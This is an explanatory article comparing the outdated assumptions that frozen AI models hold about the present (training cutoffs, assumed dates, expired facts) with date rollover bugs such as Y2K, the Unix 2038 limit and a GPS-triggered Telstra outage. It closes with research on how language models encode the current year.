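# Hidden date assumptions in trained AI models, compared with date rollover bugs

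## What a trained model takes to be the present

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Its developer collects that writing up to some date, and the finished program reflects the state of the world at that date, including who holds office, what things cost, which laws apply, and what year it is. Because the program does not change as the world does, its assumptions go out of date one by one, usually without an error message. This resembles an older family of faults, date rollover bugs such as the year 2000 problem.

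In a typical case from *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) at the University of Lodz in Poland asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct an indirect question, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood need intervention. By the team's measurement, the model's training text ends around October 2023. In February 2024, new EU rules on workplace exposure set the biological limit at exactly 15 micrograms. The model answered from older US standards, which tolerate more lead, and did not indicate that its information might be out of date.

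The case is not purely about dates, because American and European limits also differ by jurisdiction, and no EU rule covers a worker in Ohio. A careful adviser would have asked where the workers were, then looked up the rules in force there on the day of the question. Llama did neither, and a reader could not have told this from its answer.

### How a model is made, and what reaches it later

Developers begin with *pre-training*, which attaches no dates to what the model learns. The model processes a vast amount of text from web pages, books and code, predicting each next *token* (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Sentences from 2012 and 2023 change the same weights, and no record remains of which sentence caused which change. In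 *post-training*, the developer then trains the model further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant and can also instil habits, such as declining questions about recent events.

After training, the developer freezes the weights, so everyone who uses that version gets answers from the same weights, whether on its first day or three years later. More training on newer text is possible, but for a large model it is often impractical, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, where new material damages what the model had learned before. Pęzik and colleagues note that major updates are rare for these reasons. The *training cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains nothing, or almost nothing.

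A frozen model can still receive newer information when it is used, for example through the *system prompt*, text that the operator places before the conversation and that often includes today's date. Software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) published a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In June 2026, US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Opus 5 had no training data about this, so Anthropic added a short history of the events to the prompt and noted that "Claude knows about them only from this notice".

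The other route, *retrieval*, also leaves the weights unchanged. Software fetches documents or search results and gives them to the model to read. Pawel Jozefiak points out in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, a website that tracks the age of current models, that a model uses the fetched pages for one answer and then loses them, so a new chat starts from the old cutoff again. Retrieval also depends on something triggering a search. A question about lead in blood doesn't seem to depend on the date, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may miss this kind of hidden time-sensitivity, or get incomplete results when they do search.

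Many models now work as *agents*, which take actions through tools over many steps, often with stored memory. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of its most capable public model, the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. An agent may base its next fifty steps on an outdated assumption that, in a chat, would produce a wrong sentence that a person may catch.

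### Three dates and the gaps between them

The age of a model's picture of the world depends on when its training data ends and when someone uses the model. The release date, which falls between the two, gets the publicity.

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026. Jozefiak dates the release to 3 September, so the data was 126 days old at launch. Amazon has sold the model through its cloud service Bedrock since 8 September, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* puts its end of life there no earlier than 8 September 2027. By then the data will be more than sixteen months old.

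Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives almost the same intervals: the model's training data runs to January 2026, it was released on 9 June, and it will not be retired before 9 June 2027. The intervals are also similar for Fable 5.2, whose data runs to June 2026 and which, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, will not be retired before 9 November 2027. Each model is released a few months after its data ends and is guaranteed to stay in service for a year after release.

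It is harder to give a single cutoff date for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model's official data sheet, lists a cutoff of March 2026 but includes a warning that knowledge in some unnamed domains may be limited to January 2025, the cutoff for the wider Gemini 3 family. On release day, the model's knowledge could therefore have been five months out of date on some subjects and nineteen months on others.

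The table shows the gaps for these models and two older ones. Ages are in whole months. If a source gives only a month, the count starts at the end of that month.

| Model | Data ends | Released | Age of data at release | Earliest or scheduled withdrawal | Age of data then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months | 9 June 2027 | 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 8 September 2027 (Amazon Bedrock) | 16 months |
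| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 | 5 months; 19 months | – | – |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | August 2024 | 9 months | 14 January 2027 | 38 months |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | September 2021 | June 2023 | 20 months | 23 October 2026 | 60 months |

The older rows show how long models can stay in service past the guaranteed minimum. OpenAI will serve GPT-4o until 14 January 2027, more than three years after its knowledge ends by Pęzik and colleagues' measurement. Wikipedia gives the original GPT-4 a cutoff of September 2021, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled the June 2023 version for shutdown in October 2026, five years after that cutoff. OpenAI also lets some customers arrange dedicated capacity beyond a model's shutdown date. Google still runs its Gemini 2.5 models, whose data ends in January 2025, "until further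 notice" for existing users. Meta cannot withdraw Llama, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a product can suddenly start using a model that the product's developers never tested.

The published cutoffs of current models are close together. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in the latest Claude line-up. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) needed such dates to pick out puzzles that models could not have seen in training. They tested nine models, for which the developers gave cutoffs of June 2026 for three (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7) and 30 April 2026 or earlier for the other six. Many developers publish no cutoff. Jozefiak checked 20 current models in September 2026 and found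 a published cutoff for only 10. The true count is probably 11, since Jozefiak's list omits the date for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Most models' knowledge also ends less sharply than a published cutoff date suggests. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research led by Jeffrey Cheng and Marc Marone, which found that the claimed cutoff often did not match what a model had learned about different topics. Pęzik and colleagues found something similar using 1,713 questions about news events, scoring each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but not the first. Some of the first drop may be due to reticence, because the model declined to answer nearly half the questions from the middle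 period. Either way, a user who trusts the official date will expect better answers about the two years before it than the model gives.

### Four kinds of hidden assumption

A *hidden temporal assumption* is one that an answer uses but neither states nor checks. Llama would have stated its assumption if it had written "under the US limits as of 2023", and checked it if it had searched for the current limit. Most of what a model learns, such as the boiling point of water, never goes out of date, so age alone is not a problem. A hidden assumption can be right when the model is released and wrong by the following spring, even if the model hasn't changed.

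The most basic assumption a model makes about dates is today's date, which it needs to work out an age, a deadline or the meaning of "last year". If nobody supplies the date, the model falls back on whatever its training implies. The *assumed date* is the date a model treats as "now" when it answers or acts, whether or not it says so. Suppose a tenant asks in February 2027 how long remains on a ten-year lease signed in March 2019. The correct answer is just over two years, but a model with an assumed date of February 2025 will subtract correctly and still answer "just over four". Supplying the true date normally fixes this, though Google's Gemini 3 became known for rejecting 2025 as the current year.

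Some facts are true only between a start date and an end date, a period called the *validity interval*. After the end date, such a fact becomes an *expired fact*, which was true when somebody wrote the training text but is no longer true when somebody uses the model. For example, "Anthropic has suspended access to Claude Fable 5" was true from 12 June to 1 July 2026. A model whose training data stopped on 20 June would have learned about the start of the suspension but not its end. The same applies to every law, officeholder and price in force at a model's cutoff.

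Rates and quantities are different because they drift, and an outdated figure is wrong by a measurable amount. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and $8 for Fable 5.2. Anyone who budgets for the company's best public model using the June price will overestimate the input cost by 25%. This kind overlaps with the previous one, since a single list price does change on a particular day. But a model often learns only a rough figure, such as "about ten dollars", and nobody announces when a rough figure is out of date.

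A model's knowledge of how to do things can also go out of date. For years, example code for AI services set a parameter called *temperature*, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic removed it from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and a request in that version that includes it gets an error. A coding assistant trained on the old examples may well keep including the parameter. The programmer finds out within seconds, but outdated advice on how to file a form or treat an illness triggers no such error.

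Putting today's date in the system prompt corrects only the date the model assumes. Even with the right date, Llama would have had no text about the rules of February 2024. The date could at most have given it a reason to hedge.

Models that don't process language can also have hidden date assumptions. Suppose a bank trains a model on card payments from 2018 and 2019 to score purchases for fraud. In those years it was unusual, and so a little suspicious, for a retired customer to suddenly place several large online grocery orders. In April 2020, under lockdown, such orders were ordinary, but the model would have kept flagging them. The bank could not have fixed this by giving the model the date, because a model of this sort has no system prompt and perhaps no input for the year. It treats the patterns that were common in 2018 and 2019 as current. Practitioners use the term *temporal drift*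 for the growing mismatch between a fixed model and a changing world, which appears as a fall in accuracy over time. The bank is more likely to discover the errors than the person asking about lead, because customers complain when it blocks their groceries.

A trained model's hidden date assumptions resemble date rollover bugs. A programmer who stored years as two digits in 1970 made an assumption about time that was correct, useful and invisible until the calendar ran past 1999. A developer who freezes a model in 2026 also builds in assumptions that worked just as well when the training text was new. Unlike the model's assumptions, the programmer's had a failure date that anyone could calculate decades ahead.

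## How date rollover bugs work

A *date rollover bug* is a software fault that appears when a stored date passes the largest value its format or its code can handle. First, a programmer picks a format that can store only a limited range of dates. More code then comes to depend on that format, because every program that reads the stored dates has to interpret them the same way. Eventually a date falls outside the range, a program computes a wrong value from it, and other programs use that value.

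### Two-digit years

The best-known format kept only the last two digits of the year. A punched card had 80 columns for a whole record, and early computer memory cost about a dollar per bit (a 0 or 1). A decimal digit needs at least four bits, so leaving out the "19" saved eight dollars or more for every date in memory. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later chaired the US Federal Reserve, recalled in 1998 that nobody expected them to last more than a few years.

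Subtracting two-digit years works as long as both are in the same century. In 1999, a program works out the age of someone born in 1985 as 99 − 85 = 14. In 2000, it computes 00 − 85 = −85 instead of 15. A program that checks for negative ages may then stop with an error, while one that can't store a minus sign will record 85, which is a plausible age. In January 2000, a video store's computer in New York State treated a rented tape as 100 years overdue and calculated a late fee of $91,250, which is $2.50 a day for 36,500 days.

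A rollover bug can appear before the clock reaches its limit, because a calculation can involve a future date. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international year 2000 work in the mid-1990s, wrote in the Gulf Times that 10% of Visa credit-card machines couldn't handle cards expiring after 1999. Visa asked its member banks to stop issuing cards with "00" as the expiry year. In 1997 such cards repeatedly crashed one grocer's ten cash registers, which led to the first year 2000 lawsuit. An attacker who can feed a device a false time may also be able to trigger the bug early.

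### Binary counters

Digital Equipment Corporation's TOPS-10, an operating system for the PDP-10 computer, stored each date in 12 bits, enough for the numbers 0 to 4,095. It converted a date to a number with this formula:

((year − 1964) × 12 + (month − 1)) × 31 + (day − 1)

For 4 January 1975 the result is (11 × 12 + 0) × 31 + 3 = 4,095. The next day needs 4,096, which in binary is a 1 followed by twelve 0s. The 1 doesn't fit in twelve bits, and the remaining zeros are the code for 1 January 1964. Programmers called this fault DATE75. Their patch took three spare bits from elsewhere in the file system's records. Fifteen bits can hold numbers up to 32,767, the code for 1 February 2052. The patch sometimes caused new problems because other software was already using those spare bits.

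Unix, the ancestor of many current operating systems, counts the seconds since the start of 1970. Older versions keep the count in a signed 32-bit integer, whose first bit, the sign bit, marks negative numbers. That leaves 31 bits for the count, so the largest value is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647, which the clock will reach at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the addition carries into the sign bit. In the usual binary representation of negative numbers, the result is −2,147,483,648, which corresponds to 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

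AOLserver, a web server, hit this limit 32 years early. Its programmers wanted certain database requests never to time out, and instead of handling that case separately, they set the time limit to one billion seconds. On 13 May 2006, the current time plus one billion passed 2,147,483,647. The server then computed deadlines in the past and kept crashing until its operators set a shorter time limit.

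Microsoft's mail server, Exchange, failed on 1 January 2022 although its clock was correct. Updates to its malware scanner had version numbers built from the date, so the first update of 2022 was 2201010001, which combines the year (22), month (01), day (01) and a serial number (0001). The software tried to store it as a signed 32-bit integer, but the number exceeds the maximum of 2,147,483,647, as Commercial Integrator reported. A first update on 31 December 2021 would have been numbered 2,112,310,001, which fits. According to Microsoft's *Email Stuck in Exchange On-premises Transport Queues* (2022), the version check crashed the malware engine, and messages stayed in the queues of Exchange Server 2016 and 2019.

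The table gives the limits of four other formats.

| Format | Largest number | Last date it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Years since 1970 in four signed bits (OS/8, for the PDP-8 computer) | 7 | end of 1977 |
| Tenths of a second since 2000 in 32 unsigned bits (Deep Impact space probe) | 4,294,967,295 | 11 August 2013 |
| Years since 1900 in one signed byte (some optical-disc software) | 127 | end of 2027 |
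| Seconds since 1900 in 32 unsigned bits (Network Time Protocol) | 4,294,967,295 | 7 February 2036 |

Deep Impact lost contact with Earth on the day in the table.

### How one wrong date spreads

GPS satellites broadcast the time, and many networks set their clocks by that time. The older civilian signal gives the date partly as a ten-bit week number, counted from 6 January 1980. Ten bits can hold values from 0 to 1,023, so the number returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. This happened on 21 August 1999 and 6 April 2019, and will happen again on 20 November 2038. To get the correct date, a receiver has to add 1,024 weeks for each time the count has restarted.

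On 8 July 2026, 2,426 full weeks had passed since the starting date, and the satellites were broadcasting week number 378 (2,426 − 2 × 1,024). A receiver that adds 1,024 only once gets week 1,402, which is in November 2006. A GPS card in Melbourne made this error that morning and caused a national outage at Telstra, an Australian telecoms company. *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), by Technology Audit Partners, the consultancy Telstra hired to investigate, traces the sequence of events.

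The card had a different rollover date from the GPS signal. Hochstein (2026), in *Thoughts on the July 8th Telestra outage report*, points out that a vulnerable receiver need not roll over on the same day as GPS itself, and gives this model's date as 18 September 2022. This can happen if the receiver's built-in software assumes that every week number belongs to the 1,024 weeks after a chosen starting week. Counting back from the card's rollover date would put that start at 2 February 2003.

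Even then, the fault had no effect for almost four years. Telstra activated the card in October 2025 as a workaround for an unreliable connection to another time server. The card began sending the wrong date only when it restarted at 2:50 am on 8 July, after technicians replaced its chassis to fix a power supply. The manufacturer had been warning about the fault since 2020, most recently in January 2026. According to iTnews' *Telstra sowed seeds for its July mobile outage in 2020*, nobody at Telstra had made the update a priority because the card wasn't supposed to be in active use.

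The network's defence against a single bad clock failed. Machines that use the Network Time Protocol, the standard way for computers to agree on the time, compare several sources and favour those that agree with each other and are close to a reference clock. The GPS card had raised the Melbourne server to the level of Australia's national time sources. Since 2020, Telstra had also allowed its time servers to take the time from one another. They copied the date from Melbourne and passed it on until most of the available sources gave the year as 2006, and the rest of the network then adopted that date. Technology Audit Partners describe such a loop as one where "sources that appear independent are in fact validating one another".

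From about 4 am, equipment that manages phone connections began to reset, and some customers lost calls, data and access to emergency services. Telstra restored most contract customers by 12:12 pm, but some faults lasted until 11 July. One reason was that the network had recorded the wrong date for about 30,000 blocks of internet addresses. Devices using those addresses could not connect, even when the network had free capacity. Engineers had to work around the bad records and remove them later, separately from correcting the clock.

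### Errors of rule

Some date bugs occur because the code applies a wrong rule, even though the date format has enough room. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100, which are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Programmers who knew only the rule about 4 got 2000 right by luck, but their programs will wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. Those who remembered the exception for 100 but forgot the one for 400 wrote programs that wrongly treated 2000 as an ordinary year.

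Other programs did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year. On 31 December 1996, the 660 computers that controlled the production lines at two aluminium smelters, in New Zealand and Tasmania, shut down for this reason, and repairs cost more than NZ$1 million. On the last day of 2000, none of the Norwegian railway's 29 new Signatur trains would start until engineers set the trains' clocks back a month.

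A program can also misread a date that another program wrote correctly. Text messages carry the year in binary-coded decimal, which gives each decimal digit its own four bits, so "10" is 0001 0000. Software that reads those eight bits as one binary number gets 16. In January 2010 some phones therefore dated new messages 2016. The two encodings agree for every number from 0 to 9, so the fault stayed hidden from 2000 through 2009.

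### Loud and silent failures

A date bug can cause a *loud* failure, which stops something or produces an error message, or a *silent* one, in which the program continues with a plausible wrong date. The same mistake can cause either. For example, a program might calculate "one year from now" by adding 1 to the year and keeping the day and month. On 29 February 2020, this gives 29 February 2021, which doesn't exist. Python stops with an error, while JavaScript returns 1 March 2021 and continues. A calculation of this kind took Microsoft's cloud service Azure offline in February 2012 by making new virtual machines crash as they started.

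Loud failures do their damage at once, but people know where to look. Microsoft had a fix for Exchange on the day it failed. Silent failures can do more harm because nobody is looking for them. In Sheffield, England, a year 2000 fault made a computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, which doctors use to estimate the chance that a child will have Down syndrome. Nobody found the fault until 24 May 2000. By then 154 women had received wrong risk assessments. Two had abortions as a direct result, and four gave birth to babies with Down syndrome after being told that their risk was low.

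A very large error is easier to catch. Someone summoned to a South Korean court for a trial on 4 January 1900 can see that the date is wrong, whereas a risk score gives the reader no date to check. Llama's answer about lead in blood was a silent failure like the one in Sheffield, since it gave a believable recommendation without the date on which it depended. The difference is that a Sheffield programmer could have found the fault before it affected any patient, by entering one birth date and checking the calculated age.

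Many failures go unnoticed until they cause obvious problems. At Telstra, the first wrong date appeared an hour and a half before a flood of alarms alerted the company.

### Repairs

The most thorough repair is to widen the field. A four-digit year distinguishes 1900 from 2000, and a signed 64-bit count of seconds lasts about 292 billion years. But adding two digits to the year shifts every later item in a record, so the programmer has to convert the stored files and change every program that reads them. Wider binary numbers cause the same problem for programs that share data in memory. Linux has always used 64-bit time on 64-bit machines, but its developers extended it to 32-bit machines only in 2020, mainly for the small computers inside other equipment. The newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which lasts until 2137, but that doesn't help a receiver built only for the old signal.

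An easier repair for a binary date counter is to make it unsigned, so that it stores no negative numbers. An unsigned 32-bit count of seconds lasts until February 2106, but it can't represent dates before 1970, so it doesn't work for a program that stores people's birthdays.

*Windowing* keeps the two-digit years and reads each one as 19xx or 20xx, depending on which side of a chosen pivot year it falls. With a pivot of 20, the program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. On 1 January 2000, it calculates the age of the person born in 1985 as 2000 − 1985 = 15. The repair takes a few lines of code wherever the program compares or subtracts dates, and the files don't need to change.

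A window always covers exactly 100 years, so a pivot that covers more future years covers fewer past ones. A pivot of 50 would have worked until 2050, but it would have changed a pensioner's birth year from 1925 to 2025. A lower pivot gave more living people the correct birth year but stopped working sooner. Even a well-chosen window can't cover the birth years of people over 100. In December 1999, an upgrade meant to prepare social services in Bedfordshire, England, for the new year left staff unable to find out whether anyone in their care was over 100.

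Programmers could also keep two digits and shift every date back by 28 years. Weekdays repeat in a cycle of 7 and leap years in a cycle of 4, so between 1901 and 2099 the calendar repeats every 7 × 4 = 28 years. For example, 1972 and 2000 both began on a Saturday and had a 29 February. The program subtracts 28 from each year it reads and adds 28 to each year it outputs. It stores 2000 as 72 and 1985 as 57, and 72 − 57 gives the correct difference of 15 years. Weekday calculations also work, but Easter falls on different dates in the shifted years. This repair also has an end date, because 2028 becomes 100, which doesn't fit in two digits.

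### January 2020

A program with a pivot of 20 starts to fail on 1 January 2020, because it interprets the year "20" as 1920. It then calculates the age of a person born in 1985 as 1920 − 1985 = −65. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, describes windowing as moving the fault instead of fixing it.

It is uncertain how many systems had such a window. A *New Scientist* article quoted by O'Gara (2020) estimates that 80% of the computers fixed in 1999 used windowing, and describes the window as 00 to 20. Taken literally, that window includes 2020 and fails in 2021. The 80% figure also covers systems with any pivot, and many of those machines must have been scrapped long before 2020. The same article quotes Dylan Mulvin, who calls windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it postponed the problem. That seems harsh on a programmer who had a few months left and thousands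 of files to convert. But the repair was safe only if somebody replaced the system before the window ended, and Greenspan's generation had also assumed that the original programs would be replaced in time.

The best-documented failure in January 2020 was in Splunk's software for collecting and searching computer logs. According to the company's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, the software recognised dates by matching them against text patterns. A two-digit year had to begin with 9, 0 or 1, so the patterns accepted only 90 to 99 and 00 to 19. From 1 January, unpatched copies rejected "20" and either filled in the current year or misread the date. The software failed silently, giving log entries the wrong times, so searches returned wrong results and old data could be kept or deleted at the wrong moment. Customers couldn't correct the times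 afterwards and had to patch the software and load the data again.

Splunk's repair also has limits. It allows 2 as a first digit, so it works only until the end of 2029. Another pattern recognised Unix times, but only ten-digit numbers beginning with 10 to 15, so it would have failed after 1,599,999,999 seconds, on 13 September 2020. Splunk's published replacement added 16, which moved the limit to 1,699,999,999 seconds, reached on 14 November 2023. A customer who made that edit by hand and never upgraded would have had the same fault again less than four years later.

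Microsoft's old calendar program Schedule+ 1.0 had a 100-year window, from 1920 to 2019, and rejected later dates. Microsoft described this as the intended design.

The most widely reported case that month is a weaker example, because it probably wasn't a rollover. About 14,000 parking meters in New York City stopped taking cards, as did meters in dozens of other American cities. CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* quoted the city's transport department as saying that the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020. In NYC DOT's press release, *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), the manufacturer, Flowbird, blamed an anti-fraud setting that disabled card payments. It looks as if somebody had entered an expiry date and nobody had extended it. Ducklin also doubted that this was a rollover, but for a mistaken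 reason. He argued that a century error would have appeared on New Year's Day and that the meters failed on 2 January, whereas the press release dates the first rejections to Wednesday, 1 January.

Cash registers made by Novitus failed to change to 2020 in Poland, Gut and Niemiec reported for a Kraków radio station in *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce* ("Huge failure of cash registers across Poland"). Shops, pharmacies and cinemas had to stop selling, and technicians had to repair each register by hand because Novitus couldn't do it remotely. The company mentioned only a clock error, which could mean an expired date window or something else. The wrestling game *WWE 2K20* also crashed on 1 January 2020. It had come out only months earlier, so an emergency repair from 1999 can't explain the crash.

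### When the check is the fault

Code written to repair or check dates contains assumptions of its own. A patch meant to prevent a year 2000 failure crashed the computers at a ground station that processed data from five American spy satellites. The crash happened on 31 December 1999 at 7 pm in Virginia, which was midnight in Greenwich.

GPSD, a free program that passes the time from GPS receivers to other software, had a similar fault in its check for implausible week numbers. The check was a reasonable precaution because receivers often get these numbers wrong. But Tok (2021) warned in *Keeping Track of Time* that in versions 3.20 to 3.22 it would subtract 1,024 from the week number on 24 October 2021, the start of week 2,181. This would have changed the correct number to 1,157, a week in March 2002, even though no GPS rollover was due until 2038.

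The developers had released a corrected version on 21 September, and Tok published the warning eight days later. A server running the old version could have passed the wrong date to every machine that relied on it, and login systems that depend on accurate clocks would then have rejected valid users. Tok therefore advised administrators to remember 24 October, because if logins that had always worked began to fail after that date, a time server on the network might have gone back to March 2002.

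## How training gives a model its idea of today's date

Ordinary software gets the date from a clock and stores it in a known place, so an engineer can trace the fault when a time server wrongly reports March 2002. A language model has no clock, and nobody writes a year into its weights, so researchers have to infer its assumed date from its output.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University inferred a model's idea of the current year from the tense of its verbs and, separately, from its answer when asked for the year. In a finished model, both results usually fall within a year of the training cutoff. However, they come from different stages of training, and changing one can leave the other unchanged.

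### The year in a model's verbs

English writers use the past tense for past years ("In 1960 there was") and the future tense for future years ("In 2060 there will be"). A model trained on their text learns this pattern, so the verb it predicts must change at some year. To find that year, the Stanford team gave models the words "In [year] there" and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They grouped present and future together because "is" can also describe a future event, as in "In 2027 there is an election scheduled".

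The *associative year* is the first year *y*, within a chosen range, for which

P(past tense after "In *y* there") < P(present or future tense after "In *y* there")

Suppose a model gives the past tense 70% after "In 2021 there", 55% after 2022 and 30% after 2023, and nearly all the rest to the other group of verbs. Its associative year is 2023, the first of the three years for which the past tense is less likely than the other group. The five verbs together get more than 90% of the probability on average, so ignoring other words makes little difference. The associative year is somewhat like the pivot in windowing, since years on either side of it are treated differently. Unlike the associative year, the pivot was chosen by a programmer, and another programmer could find it in the code.

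The team measured 13 *base models*, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. On average, the associative year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years, or about ten months. Four models had the right year, seven were one year off and two were two years off. Eight of the nine wrong years were too early, perhaps because people keep writing about a year for decades. At the end of 2023, much of the existing text about 2022 had been written in 2022 or earlier, so it tended to use "is" and "will".

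Three of the thirteen models are different sizes of one model, Pythia, trained on the same text, so thirteen overstates the number of separate cases. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. In one strange result, the verbs switched in January 2029 for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, whose data ends in December 2023.

The switch also appeared with six other openings and with twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021", so it does not depend on one phrase.

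Researchers can also trace OLMo 2's associative year to its training data, which its developer, Ai2, publishes. Pre-training had a long stage on general web text, then a shorter one on a smaller, higher-quality selection. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-weight version and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion one. Van Adrichem and colleagues then counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. Calculated from those counts alone, the associative year was 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The model's verbs therefore roughly follow those in its training text, and a modest amount of newer text at the end was enough to move them by two years. Post-training hardly changed the model's choice of verbs.

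A model's factual answers were a much poorer guide to its assumed date. The team asked OLMo 2 about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics or the prime minister of Italy. The base versions gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time, and an answer that had been correct earlier 81% of the time. So a model that uses verb tenses as if it were 2023 may still name the 2016 Olympic host as the latest. The team also replaced the year in the prompt with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models preferred the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, long after the models' training data ended.

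### The year a model states

The *declarative year* is the year a model states when asked what year it is. The Stanford team gave each model ten prompts, took its most probable answer to each, and rounded the average to a whole year. Finished models got instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models, which only continue text, got openings such as "Today, the year is".

Before post-training, a model hardly gives a consistent answer about the current year. At the end of pre-training, the smaller OLMo 2's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6%. Web pages and novels contain sentences like "the year is 1887" for all sorts of years, and nothing leads a base model to single out the year in which its data ends.

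After the first step of post-training, which uses example answers, the same model gave 2023 for all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. This change could have happened because the examples teach a model to answer questions directly, or because they contain years, most often 2023.

To separate the two, the team repeated this step with altered examples. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the set. The resulting model again gave only one year, but a different one, 2021, with a probability of about 19%. Next, they kept all the examples and shifted every four-digit number by a fixed amount. When they added 200, the model gave the year as 2223, and when they subtracted 35, it gave 1988. Training a model to answer questions therefore makes it settle on one year, and the years in the examples largely determine which.

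A developer assembles those examples separately from the main training text, and they could easily be older or newer than that text. If a company reused examples from 2024 for a model with data up to 2026, the model would probably state too early a year. Fixing the year this firmly may also be one reason some models reject a later date.

The year a commercial model states seems to roughly match how recent its knowledge is. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) asked Claude and GPT models for today's date and found that their answers correlated fairly well with the dates when their knowledge of events ran out. Shankar left out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API adds the true date to every request.

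In the models with shifted examples, the stated year and the year at which the verbs change tense can be far apart. The model that stated 2223 still changed tense at 2022, and the one that stated 1988 changed at 2020. The second model would therefore give the year as 1988 and then write "In 2015 there was". The two years sometimes moved together, as when an 18-year forward shift led the model to state 2041 and change tense at 2040.

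Putting today's date in the system prompt can create a milder version of the same split, because the prompt usually changes the year the model states but not the verb tenses it uses. A model that has just correctly given the year as 2026 may still say that a trade fair in spring 2025 will take place.

### Looking for the year inside a model

A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can replace or erase some of these numbers partway through and see whether the output changes. This causal test shows which numbers the output depends on, whereas a correlation could be a coincidence.

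For the verbs, van Adrichem and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. They ran the model on pairs of prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2060, there". They took the component of the activations at the end of "2060" along a single direction, which is one number, and substituted it at the same place in the 1960 run. If that direction links the year to the tense, the model should now continue the 1960 sentence with "will" instead of "was".

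Between layers 4 and 22, the team found a direction (a *one-dimensional subspace*) that controlled the tense in this way. The method learned the direction from 20,480 pairs of prompts, and the team tested it on another 1,024. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of pairs, those where both years take the same tense anyway. The method found no such direction in a copy of the model with random weights.

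The team also tested numbers that look like years but aren't. They took the component from the end of "1945" in the sum "7 * 8 + 1945" and put it into a sentence about a real year. In several early layers, the component controlled the tense more than 90% of the time, but in late layers it mostly failed to. The model apparently treats any year-like number as a year in its early layers and separates dates from sums in later ones.

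The results for the stated year were less clear. The team switched off parts of the calculation, one token and five neighbouring layers at a time, while the model answered four differently worded requests for the date. The parts that mattered most varied with the wording, and the team found no pathway that all four wordings shared. Often the first token of the prompt had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the same test on the verb task, the largest effects came from the tokens of the year in early layers and from the last word in later ones.

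This negative result is weaker than the positive one. The team searched for a single direction only in the verb task. For the stated year, they measured the effect only on its first three digits, such as "202", so they would have missed any part of the model that chooses between 2023 and 2024. The two tasks may also share a mechanism that switching off parts doesn't reveal. The retraining results hold either way, because they show directly that one year can shift by two centuries while the other doesn't change.

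After correcting the clocks, Telstra's engineers could search the address records for the remaining wrong dates. Nobody knows of a place in a model where one correction would fix both the verb tenses in its output and the year it gives as the current one.

The largest of the 13 base models has 20 billion weights, and the largest model in any of the Stanford tests has 27 billion. The search for a direction covered one model, and the retraining used a model with only 1 billion weights. The best commercial models are probably much larger, and outsiders can't repeat the internal tests on them without access to their activations. All the prompts were in English, and the associative year depends on one grammatical cue, verb tense. Mandarin verbs have no tense, so a Chinese version would need another cue, such as words for "already" and "not yet".

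### Why knowledge ends before the announced date

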